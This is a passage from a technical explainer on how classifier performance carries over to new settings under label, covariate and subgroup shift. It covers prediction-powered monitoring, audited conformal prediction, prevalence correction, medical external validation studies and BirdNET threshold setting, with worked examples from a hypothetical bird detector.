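- SliceTeller, which the same paper describes, searches for combinations of metadata that often occur with particular predictions.
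- *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts named concepts and then derives the category from them, so that it can explain failures in terms of those concepts. Training this extra model adds to the cost, and someone has to supply the concepts.
- *GH-ESD* (2025) forms hypotheses about which patterns in an image cause failures, then tests each one statistically. It is designed for models that locate objects in images.

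A search through many small groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% everywhere, and a search examines 200 groups of 20 inputs each. About three of the groups will have an observed error rate of 20% or more. The ecologists should therefore confirm any group the search finds with new labelled examples.

Slice discovery methods also need enough errors to find a group. If the labelled data include only 10 clips of the similar species, a method has about four errors to use. *GH-ESD* adds that existing benchmarks for slice discovery mostly use simplified shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so good results on them may not extend to less obvious categories.

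### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labelling is slow, but a second model can label thousands of clips cheaply. Its labels may be wrong, so the ecologists cannot simply count the disagreements between the two models as errors. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small set of true labels:

estimated error rate = η × U + (T − η × L)

U is the error rate on the unlabelled clips measured against the second model's labels, and L is the same measure on the labelled clips. T is the true error rate on the labelled clips. η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

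Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 5% on 10,000 unlabelled clips and 6% on 200 labelled clips, and the true labels give 12% on those same 200. With η = 1, the estimate is 5% + (12% − 6%) = 11%. With η = 0, the estimate uses only the true labels and is 12%.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the second model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled clips are random samples from the same setting. A good second model only makes the estimate more precise. If both models have learned the same shortcut, the best value of η is close to zero, and the unlabelled clips help very little.

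*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses this estimate to monitor a classifier over time. The monitor calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began and an upper limit for the error rate in the source setting, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the user sets, whatever kind of shift occurs and however poor the second model is, but the monitor needs some true labels at every step.

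In the tests, each step supplied 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the limit on false alarms was usually 25%. The table shows when the true error rate first exceeded the tolerated level and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Test | Level exceeded | Alarm with prediction-powered monitoring | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
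| Language model with harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the photograph test. Adding the second model's labels saved 30 to 40 steps, a modest gain. Better second models helped more. In the language model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

All the monitors were slow partly because they track an average since the start, so the early, easy inputs dilute the later errors. Averaging over categories causes a similar problem. If the similar species rises from 1% to 3% of non-target clips at the first site, the bird detector's overall error rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.7%. A monitor with a tolerance of 1 percentage point would not raise an alarm, although precision would fall from 90% to 79%. The ecologists could avoid this by monitoring only the share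 of reports that are false.

### Audited conformal prediction

Labelled examples from the new setting can also help a user decide which answers to trust. Conformal prediction replaces each answer with a set of possible labels, called a prediction set. It uses labelled examples to choose how large the sets must be to contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. This percentage is called coverage.

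The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the inputs it receives and fails on the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by containing the true label for every memorised input and for none of the others.

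Their method adds an audit model, which predicts whether the original classifier is right. With two categories, it works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples from the new setting at random into two halves.
2. On one half, record whether each of the classifier's answers is right, and train the audit model to predict this. It can use the input itself, the classifier's confidence and the input's distance from the training data.
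3. Replace the classifier's scores. If the classifier answers "tumour" and the audit model gives it a 30% chance of being right, "tumour" gets 30% and "no tumour" gets 70%.
4. Use the other half to choose the threshold for the prediction sets.

Another version keeps the original scores but requires 90% coverage separately for inputs with high and low audit scores, at several cutoffs.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on images of tissue that may contain a tumour. The classifier had trained on one hospital's images. In the new setting, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another. The table gives coverage for the least reliable images, where the classifier was right on at most a third of similar images. It also gives the average number of labels per set over all images. A doctor who gets a set with both labels learns only that the classifier is unsure.

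| Method | Coverage, 200 labelled images | Coverage, 2,000 labelled images | Set size, 200 | Set size, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 18% | 24% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| With temperature scaling | 25% | 29% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Audit model, new scores | 64% | 90% | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Audit model, separate coverage | 75% | 88% | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Retrained classifier | 86% | 91% | 1.39 | 1.13 |

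All five methods averaged about 90% coverage, so average coverage would not have distinguished them. Temperature scaling helped very little. The audit model greatly improved coverage on the least reliable images while keeping the sets small.

Retraining on the new labels gave even better coverage for these images, but with larger sets. On ordinary photographs in ten categories, a classifier retrained with 200 labels listed an average of nine categories per photograph, so its sets were almost useless. A classifier retrained with 2,000 labels covered 81% of the least reliable photographs, compared with 89% for the audit model with new scores.

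Like a small random sample, the audit model's training set contains few examples from a rare group. With 200 labelled tissue images, the model trains on 100, of which only about 10 come from the new hospital. The ecologists could give it more examples of the similar species, but they would then have to weight the calibration examples to match the real mix. The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration examples resemble later inputs, so it also fails if the mix changes afterwards.

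Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit for the version with separate coverage. For inputs on which the classifier really is unreliable, and a target of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is:

90% − 1.1 × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs that are unreliable)

The audit model puts an input in the wrong group when it classifies an unreliable input as reliable, or the reverse. If 5% of inputs are unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee falls to 46%. If 20% are unreliable, the guarantee is 79% at the same error rate. The audit model therefore must be more accurate when the confusable category is rarer.

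## Which validation results carry over to a new setting

Validation results are useful in another setting only if something about the inputs stays the same there. What stays the same depends on the kind of shift.

### What each shift leaves unchanged

| Change | What stays the same | Results that carry over | Results to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Inputs within each category | True and false positive rates, AUROC | Prevalence, precision, calibration |
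| Covariate shift | Probability of each label given the full input | That probability, if the classifier has learned it | Both rates, precision, usually calibration |
| Mix shift | Inputs within each subcategory | The rate for each subcategory | Negative mix, pooled false positive rate, precision |
| New category | Nothing that covers the new inputs | The validation procedure | The new category's rate and share |

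A detector's answer depends only on the input. In a label shift, target clips sound the same in both settings, and so do non-target clips, so the share of each that reaches the threshold stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write this as q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), where ŷ is the classifier's answer, p describes the source setting and q the new one. The AUROC carries over for the same reason. Han and colleagues show that the coverage of prediction sets also carries over if they use a separate threshold for each category. Precision changes because it depends on the prevalence.

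In a covariate shift, each input keeps its probability of being a target, but a user who knows only the score needs an average over all inputs with that score:

P(target | score) = sum over those inputs of P(target | input) × (the input's share among them)

Accuracy within each group carries over to the new setting but the groups' shares do not, so accuracy at 80% confidence fell from 80% to 68% when group B became more common. The score remains calibrated if all inputs with the same score have the same probability of being classified correctly. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that a classifier able to learn the true probabilities would be calibrated in both settings. For other classifiers, *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that weighting the source examples to resemble the new inputs restores approximate calibration if the weights are known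 or can be estimated well. If the weights are unknown and can take any form, no such guarantee is possible.

In a mix shift, the rates of 0.1% and 40% for the two kinds of non-target clip carry over from the first bird site to the second, but the pooled rate of 0.5% does not.

A new category adds an unknown false positive rate. If clips of a previously unrecorded frog make up 10% of non-target clips at the first site, the pooled false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the detector never mistakes the frog for the target, to 10.4%, if it always does. The ecologists can still apply their validation plan to the frog clips.

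### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Under a label shift, a simple correction updates the scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is a target are:

odds = φ/(1 − φ) × p(x | target) / p(x | not target)

Only the prevalence φ changes in a label shift. If φ′ is the new prevalence, dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels the last fraction:

new odds = old odds × [φ′/(1 − φ′)] / [φ/(1 − φ)]

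new logit = old logit + ln[φ′/(1 − φ′)] − ln[φ/(1 − φ)]

If the prevalence rises from 5% to 10%, the odds are multiplied by 2.1, and a score of 60% becomes 76%. With more than two categories, the user multiplies each category's score by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call this formula well known and add a way to use it when nobody knows the new shares:

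1. Start with the shares in the training data.
2. Correct every new input's scores using the current shares.
3. Average the corrected scores to get new shares.
4. Repeat until the shares stop changing.

This is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested it on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on two equally common categories. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the category's share estimated by EM and by an older method based on error rates.

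| True share | EM estimate | Error-rate estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though both methods put the share too close to 50%. The older method probably did so because Saerens and colleagues computed the error rates on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. These rates should come from examples that the classifier did not train on.

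### Estimating the new prevalence

The older method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true category. For a detector, the share of inputs it reports as the target, R, is:

R = TPR × φ′ + FPR × (1 − φ′)

Both rates carry over under a label shift, and R requires no labels, so the user can solve for the prevalence:

φ′ = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of categories and prove that the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grow. The classifier may be inaccurate or badly calibrated. The proof requires three conditions:

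- The shift is a pure label shift.
- Every category in the new setting also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so that no two mixes of categories produce the same mix of answers.

Their motivating example is a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. If X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same in both months, and so do X-rays of patients without it, the formula gives the new prevalence. The formula would give the wrong prevalence if another winter illness that resembles pneumonia on X-rays had also become more common.

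### How both methods fail at the second bird site

The bird detector reports the target in 16.0% of clips at the second site. With the rates from the first site, the estimated prevalence is:

φ′ = (0.160 − 0.005) / (0.900 − 0.005) = 17.3%

The true prevalence is 5%, as it was at the first site. The formula attributes the extra reports to the target because all negatives share the label "not the target", which doesn't show that their mix has changed. EM would give the same estimate for a detector whose calibrated scores took only two values.

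Using 17.3% to correct the scores multiplies the odds by about 4:

(0.173/0.827) / (0.05/0.95) = 3.97

A report with 90% confidence now gets 97%, but only 28% of reports are right, so overconfidence grows from 62 to 69 percentage points. The number of errors may also grow, because if the ecologists keep a threshold of 80%, clips that originally scored just over 50% now pass it.

Nothing in the calculation reveals the error, since the estimate is between 0 and 1 and exactly reproduces the observed share of reports. The prevalence never changed, so using the correct value would have left the scores as they were, overconfident by 62 points.

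Methods that guarantee a minimum precision depend on the same assumption. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies how to choose molecules for laboratory tests while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of non-targets among those chosen. One method ranks each candidate's score among the scores of all the labelled non-targets. Its limit holds for any prevalence, provided non-targets have the same score distribution in both settings. A related method that also uses the labelled targets can exceed its limit when only prevalence changes. If non-targets rise from 20% to 80% of candidates, the actual rate can reach almost 40% under a nominal limit of 10%.

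A change in the non-targets' scores can do more damage. In Choi's worst cases, a small share of unusual non-targets raises the false discovery rate to nearly 100% when there are many candidates. Reaching the threshold looks like strong evidence that a clip is a target at the first bird site, where 0.5% of non-target clips reach it, but at the second site 12.1% do.

### Giving the confusable category its own label

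The two-class estimate fails because the change happened within one class. Once the similar species has its own label, the same change is a label shift with three categories.

New labels alone are not enough if the detector still gives only two answers. Let t, s and u be the shares of target clips, clips of the similar species and unrelated clips. The share of reports gives one equation:

0.90t + 0.40s + 0.001u = 0.160

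The three shares also add up to 1, so there are two equations for three unknowns. Any target share from 0% to 17.6% fits both equations, with a corresponding share of the similar species.

The ecologists need another answer that the classifier gives at different rates for the two species. Suppose they retrain it with three possible answers and measure the following rates (again invented) on labelled clips.

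| Answer | Target clips | Similar species | Unrelated sounds | All clips at the second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 90% | 40% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| "Similar species" | 5% | 50% | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| "Neither" | 5% | 10% | 99.7% | 69.4% |

The second row supplies the missing equation:

0.05t + 0.50s + 0.002u = 0.146

The solution is 5% target clips, 28.5% clips of the similar species and 66.5% unrelated clips. These are the true shares, and finding them required no labeled clips from the second site.

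The score correction now works too. Among reports at the first site, 90.5% are targets, 7.6% are the similar species and 1.9% are unrelated sounds. Suppose the classifier gives every report these three percentages as its scores. The correction multiplies each score by the change in that category's share of all clips. The factor is 1 for the target, whose share has not changed, 30 for the similar species, which rose from 0.95% to 28.5% of clips, and 0.71 for unrelated sounds. Rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives the target a score of 28%, which matches the precision at the second site.

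This repair has several conditions:

- The classifier's answers must distinguish the two species at least partly. If it uses only pitch and the species share the same pitch, their columns in the table are identical and the equations have no unique solution.
- Someone must have labelled enough clips of the similar species to measure its column.
- Each species must sound the same at both sites, and no further confusable category may appear.

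The second condition can limit the method in practice. If the 40% comes from 100 clips, its 95% interval is about 30% to 50%. Across that interval, with the other rates held fixed, the estimated prevalence of the target falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also grows as the columns become more alike.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a version for cases where nobody has listed the subcategories. The method assumes that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that only their shares change, then estimates those shares from unlabelled data. The paper tested it on synthetic data and satellite or aerial images. A subclass with almost no training examples would still be a problem, because the method would have little information about what that subclass's inputs look like.

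### Causal conditions for carrying a result over

All these calculations assume that some rate stays the same, which cannot be justified from the numbers alone. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe that researchers usually list threats to applying a result elsewhere but seldom state what would justify doing so. They set out to formulate such justifications, which they call "licenses to transport".

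One of their examples is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles at that age) × (age group's share in New York)

The pooled false positive rate has the same form, with species in place of age groups.

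In another version, the trial recorded language skills instead of age. Skills depend on age but do not influence the treatment's effect, and they differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies without reweighting if skills differ because New Yorkers learn languages earlier and the cities have the same age distribution, but not if New Yorkers are older. Data on treatment, outcome and skills can be identical in the two cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

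A selection diagram represents assumptions about how populations differ. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra arrow points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between populations. A variable without an extra arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in each population.

For the bird detector, the site affects which species sing, and the species determines the sound. The rates for each species carry over if the site has no other influence on the recordings. With a noisier recorder or a local dialect, the site would also affect the sound directly, and the ecologists would have to measure the rates again.

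The groups also have to match the cause of the errors. Suppose the ecologists group clips by time of day instead of species. At the first site, the similar species sings only at dawn, when it makes up 4% of non-target clips, so the false positive rate is 1.7% at dawn and 0.1% at other times. The ecologists cannot predict a rate above 1.7% by reweighting these two groups, but the actual rate at the second site is 12.1%.

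Following earlier work, Lipton and colleagues consider label shift plausible when the category causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms or a species produces a song, and covariate shift plausible when the input causes the category.

Sometimes the assumptions determine only a range for the classifier's performance in the new setting. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) develops a method for computing the worst performance compatible with a causal diagram and the source data. In its constructed example, a classifier has error rates of 1% and 4% in two source settings and 49% in the new one, so success in two settings may be weak evidence of success in a third. If the ecologists know the classifier's false positive rate for each category but nothing about the new site's birds, they can conclude only that its overall false positive rate there is between 0.1% and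 40%. If a bird survey shows that the similar species makes up at most 10% of non-target clips, the upper limit falls to 4.1%.

### External validation in medicine

Medical studies often report both internal and external results for the same model. In *Finding Holes*, a classifier looks for cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern of cells, in prostate cancer samples. The internal cohorts came from two sources and the external ones from three others.

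| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The classifier found the pattern almost as often in the external cohorts, but its false positive rate was four times as high. If 20% of samples had the pattern in both settings, precision would fall from 77% to 43%. The higher false positive rate could come from more confusable tissue among the negatives or from differences in how laboratories prepare or scan samples, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

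Tuberculosis screening gives clearer evidence about a confusable category. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like active disease on a chest X-ray. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of screening software, cites a South African study of a program called qXR. At a score threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate was 12.7% in people without previous tuberculosis and 62.7% in people with it. If both rates stayed the same in a new setting, the overall false positive rate would be about 18% where 10% of people without active disease had previously had tuberculosis, and 33% where 40% had.

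Other studies also found more false positives in people with previous tuberculosis, but the rates varied. Two programs in the review, set to detect about 90% of cases, had false positive rates of about 40% in people without previous tuberculosis and 76% to 78% in people with it. *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* found that using X-ray signs suggestive of tuberculosis gave false positive rates of 2.8% in people without previous tuberculosis and 12.4% in people with it. The finding that scars cause false positives therefore seems to carry over to new settings, but the rates apply only to a particular reading method, threshold and population.

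Studies may also count different people as negatives. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports a specificity of 83.6% for tuberculosis software, even at the lowest threshold for which it had laboratory data. Three earlier studies of qXR version 3 reported specificities from below 50% to 62%, at thresholds that detected 90% of cases. Those studies included only people with a valid laboratory test, all of whom had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, whereas the later study estimated specificity for everyone screened. Both results are valid for the groups they cover, but the higher one does not apply to a clinic that sees only patients with symptoms.

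Categories can differ between settings. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a collection that divides breast tumours into six subtypes. They tested it on two collections that use only five and omit "claudin-low", so every claudin-low answer counted as an error.

| Collection | Patients | Accuracy, six answers | Accuracy, five answers | Five answers and prevalence correction |
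|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-BRCA | 987 | 73.8% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| GSE21653 | 266 | 63.2% | 68.4% | 74.1% |

Removing the impossible answer raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points without retraining. Liu and colleagues describe this as a change in the rules of evaluation rather than an improvement in the classifier. The prevalence correction improved the Brier score but lowered the subtypes' average F1, so it did not help all subtypes equally.

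They also tested whether unlabelled predictions could reveal the missing subtype. EM still estimated its share at 7.5%, and the other methods failed too. The estimate may even be a reasonable description of the tumours, because the five-subtype standard gives such tumours another label. Users have to check a collection's documentation to find out which labels it allows.

Average predictions can look accurate while the individual ones are overconfident. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts which heart surgery patients will need a long stay in intensive care. In the external data, the predicted number of long stays was within 5% of the actual number, but the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and the calibration slope from 0.97 to 0.63. The calibration slope is the factor by which the logits should be multiplied, so a value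 below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. Multiplying the logit by 0.63 alone turns a prediction of 90% into about 80%.

### What several external sites add

One external site gives one result, which may be unusually good or bad. With several, researchers can estimate how much performance varies between sites and predict the range for the next one:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

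Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2 when there are many sites. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ². Adding sites narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide if true performance differs between sites.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 34 reports on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The average AUROC was 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. On the logit scale, the average is 2.35, τ² is 0.665 and the SE is about 0.14, which gives a prediction interval of 2.35 ± 1.68, or 0.66 to 0.98 as an AUROC. A hospital that expected an AUROC of about 0.91 from a new model could therefore get one that is barely useful. Differences between models and definitions of sepsis, as well as between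 hospitals, contribute to this variation.

Data on a single model avoid part of that problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

| Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
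| Actual deaths / predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new hospital it could predict far too many deaths or far too few. The calibration slope is more consistent. Its whole interval is below 1, so a new hospital can expect predictions that are too extreme.

The average can also hide poor results at particular sites. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found that classifiers for lupus, an autoimmune disease, had an average specificity of 94% in studies with only internal validation and 92% in nine studies with external validation. The 95% prediction intervals for the external studies were 53% to 99% for specificity and 32% to 99% for sensitivity.

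Developers can produce similar evidence before release by leaving out each site in turn. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* applied this approach to clinics. On average, external AUROC was only 0.012 lower than internal AUROC, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 either way, but the difference varied considerably between countries.

A prediction interval assumes that the next site resembles the sampled sites. If the similar species were absent from all ten bird sites, the interval would be narrow but would not apply to a site where that species is common.

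### Is a model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that prediction models are never truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011 in Great Britain and Ireland, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. EuroSCORE's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing overestimate. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring afterwards.

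The argument against relying on local studies alone is partly practical. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Against reflexive recalibration* that about 5,000 hospitals in the United States have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb requiring at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. A unit of that size might take years to collect that many.

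Swaminathan and colleagues also object to recalibrating a model without finding out why it was miscalibrated. Suppose a model for cancer recurrence from hospital A does badly at hospital B because B's pathologists grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading system, the original model would soon work better there than a recalibrated one. Knowing the cause can also help hospitals that did no study of their own. For example, clinics tend to record a family history of prostate cancer only when it is remarkable, while research studies record every case, so family history predicts more in clinical data.

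Their examples support looking for causes, but the evidence has limits. They selected studies that discussed miscalibration in detail. Many of the explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed them afterwards and did not test them separately.

A widely used sepsis model shows why developers might prefer local fitting. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average of 0.65 in independent studies, though results varied very widely. The second version trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*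 found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but also low precision and many alerts. Another hospital's model would have different fitted values, so these results are evidence about the training procedure more than about that hospital's model. The study still recommends local validation.

The two positions are compatible if users separate rates that have a stable cause from quantities that depend on the site. If the ecologists only recalibrated the bird detector at the second site, they would lower the confidence of its reports from 90% to 28%. That would be far too low at a third site where the target is equally common but the similar species is absent, because 98% of reports there would be right. The rates of 90%, 40% and 0.1%, together with a record of the threshold, recorder and birds used to measure them, are more reusable.

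Once the ecologists know the mix of birds at a new site, they can also use these rates to predict precision there, then test the prediction by checking a random sample of reports. If only 5 of 50 reports from the second site were correct, instead of the expected 14, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They would have reason to suspect that a rate had changed, that their estimate of the mix was wrong, or that their list was missing a confusable species.

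## Wildlife sound recognition across sites

The bird detector in the earlier examples is invented, but ecologists have the same problem with real classifiers. Two of the best known are BirdNET, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, and Google's Perch. Both are pretrained, and people use them in many places where nobody has tested them.

### From sound to species scores

Both classifiers work in the same basic way:

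1. Cut the recording into clips of a few seconds.
2. Turn each clip into a spectrogram, an image that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.
3. Use a neural network to reduce the spectrogram to a list of features.
4. Compute a logit for each species from these features, and convert it to a score.
5. Report every species whose score reaches the threshold.

BirdNET uses 3-second clips and covers about 6,500 species. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of Perch, which uses 5-second clips, computes 1,536 features and has 14,795 classes.

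BirdNET can report several species in one clip. Perch was trained with softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1, so two birds that sing equally clearly in one clip get at most 50% each. Users can apply a sigmoid to Perch's logits, but softmax training does not control the logits' overall level. *Beyond Discrimination* (Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2026) calls a Perch logit of 7 relatively low, yet a sigmoid turns it into a score of 99.9%.

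### Training recordings and field recordings

Bird classifiers mostly train on focal recordings of one bird, but a field recorder picks up sound from every direction, including distant birds, overlapping species, insects, rain and traffic. A distant song can lose the quiet notes that distinguish it from a similar species' song, and two overlapping songs can together resemble a third.

Márquez-Rodríguez, Mohedano-Munoz and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* that BirdNET's training data favour certain regions and focus on target sounds rather than whole soundscapes. In unfamiliar places, false detections often come from other animals, human activity or weather. For Doñana National Park in Spain, they trained a separate detector that only decides whether any bird is singing. Every species classifier they tested did better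 when given only the segments this detector selected. Such a filter can remove wind and traffic, but not the song of a similar species.

### Setting a threshold for each species

Ecologists usually choose a threshold by checking a sample of reports. Amorós-Ausina, Schuchmann and colleagues (2024), in *Living Together, Singing Together*, did this for three wrens in the Pantanal, the wetland where Jahn and colleagues monitored lapwings:

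1. They ran BirdNET on a year of recordings from five stations, with a threshold of 0.1.
2. For each species, they drew 50 random reports from each score band (0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3 and so on), or 450 in total.
3. An experienced observer listened to each clip and recorded whether the species was there.
4. They converted the scores to logits and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance that a report is correct at each score.
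5. They solved for the score at which this chance reached 90%.

The regression has the same form as Platt scaling. With intercept α, slope β and desired chance p, the threshold on the logit scale is:

threshold = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − α) / β

If α is 1 and β is 1.5 (invented values), the threshold is a score of 0.69 for a 90% chance of being correct, 0.79 for 95% and 0.92 for 99%. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the probability it was chosen to give. Reports above the threshold are usually more likely to be correct than reports exactly at it, so the precision of all accepted reports should exceed the chosen probability.

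The method failed for the Moustached Wren, as no threshold gave a 90% chance of a correct identification. Precision was 87% for scores between 0.5 and 0.7 but 75% for scores above 0.7, and a logistic curve cannot rise and then fall. With 100 clips checked in the lower band and 150 in the upper, the drop is probably not due to chance alone. The classifier may be giving very high wren scores to another sound, but the study did not test this.

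In *Hearing to the Unseen*, Bota, Manzano-Rubio and colleagues (2023) studied two forests in northern Spain and set BirdNET's thresholds for the Coal Tit and the Short-toed Treecreeper so that a detection had a 95% chance of being correct. A person found the Coal Tit in 42 of 100 recordings, each 15 minutes long. BirdNET found it in 38 of these at a threshold of 0.1, but in only 23 at the chosen threshold of 0.247. The higher threshold removed just one recording in which BirdNET had wrongly reported the species.

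In *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) looked for one threshold for all species, using 930 minutes of sound from a roof in Munich. With default settings and a filter for location and week, BirdNET reported 93 species, while two experts found 23. The researchers then chose the settings with the highest F1 for species lists covering different lengths of time.

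| Place | Species | Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantanal | Buff-breasted Wren | 90% chance of being correct | 0.603 |
| Pantanal | Thrush-like Wren | 90% chance of being correct | 0.428 |
| Pantanal | Moustached Wren | 90% chance of being correct | None found |
| Northern Spain | Coal Tit | 95% chance of being correct | 0.247 |
| Northern Spain | Short-toed Treecreeper | 95% chance of being correct | 0.335 |
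| Munich | All | Best F1, list for each minute | 0.54 |
| Munich | All | Best F1, list for the whole survey | 0.80 |

The Spanish thresholds are lower than the Brazilian ones even though they correspond to a higher probability that a detection is correct. Differences between species, sites and BirdNET versions must therefore affect the thresholds more than the difference in probability does.

In Munich, the best threshold was higher for longer periods because a single false report puts a species on the list for the whole survey, while a species that is present has many chances to get a high score. At 0.80, BirdNET listed 18 of the experts' 23 species and two others. One of those two, the Song Thrush, was present but the experts had missed it. However, Fairbairn and colleagues chose the settings and measured their performance on the same recordings, so those settings would probably do less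 well elsewhere.

A threshold chosen this way is based on precision, so it may not suit a site with a different mix of birds. Amorós-Ausina and colleagues therefore recommend using their thresholds only as starting points in other regions.

### False species in Gothenburg

Long surveys reveal even very rare errors. In *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings*, Eldesoky, Gil and colleagues (2025) ran BirdNET on 10,691 hours of sound recorded at 30 sites in Gothenburg, Sweden, between April and June 2024. They restricted BirdNET to 343 species that people had previously observed in the city.

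BirdNET reported 338 of these species at a threshold of 0.1 and 206 at 0.85. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 added 15 species, each with one or two reports. An ornithologist listened to all of these reports and found that every one was false. This check covered only species with no reports at 0.85 or above, so common species may still have had many correct reports between 0.80 and 0.85.

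A threshold of 0.85 did not produce a reliable species list either. The ornithologist checked up to 50 recordings for each of the 206 species.

| Share of checked reports that were correct | Number of species |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26 |
| Over 60% but below 100% | 17 |
| 2% to 60% | 17 |
| 0% | 146 |

For about 71% of the species on the list, every report in the sample was therefore wrong. Most individual reports were probably right, though, because these species had few reports each. After the checks, Eldesoky and colleagues used a second model to decide which unchecked reports to keep, and the final dataset has 96% as many records as the original.

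The survey contains about 12.8 million 3-second clips, which helps explain this. If BirdNET falsely reported an absent species in one clip per million, it would still produce about 13 false reports of that species. An ordinary test could not rule out such a low rate, because that would take about 3 million clips without an error.

### Calibration in different collections

Classifier scores would be easier to use if they meant the same thing at every site. Schwinger and colleagues tested whether they do, using four classifiers and eight collections of field recordings that experts had labelled. They left out BirdNET because its training data overlapped with these collections.

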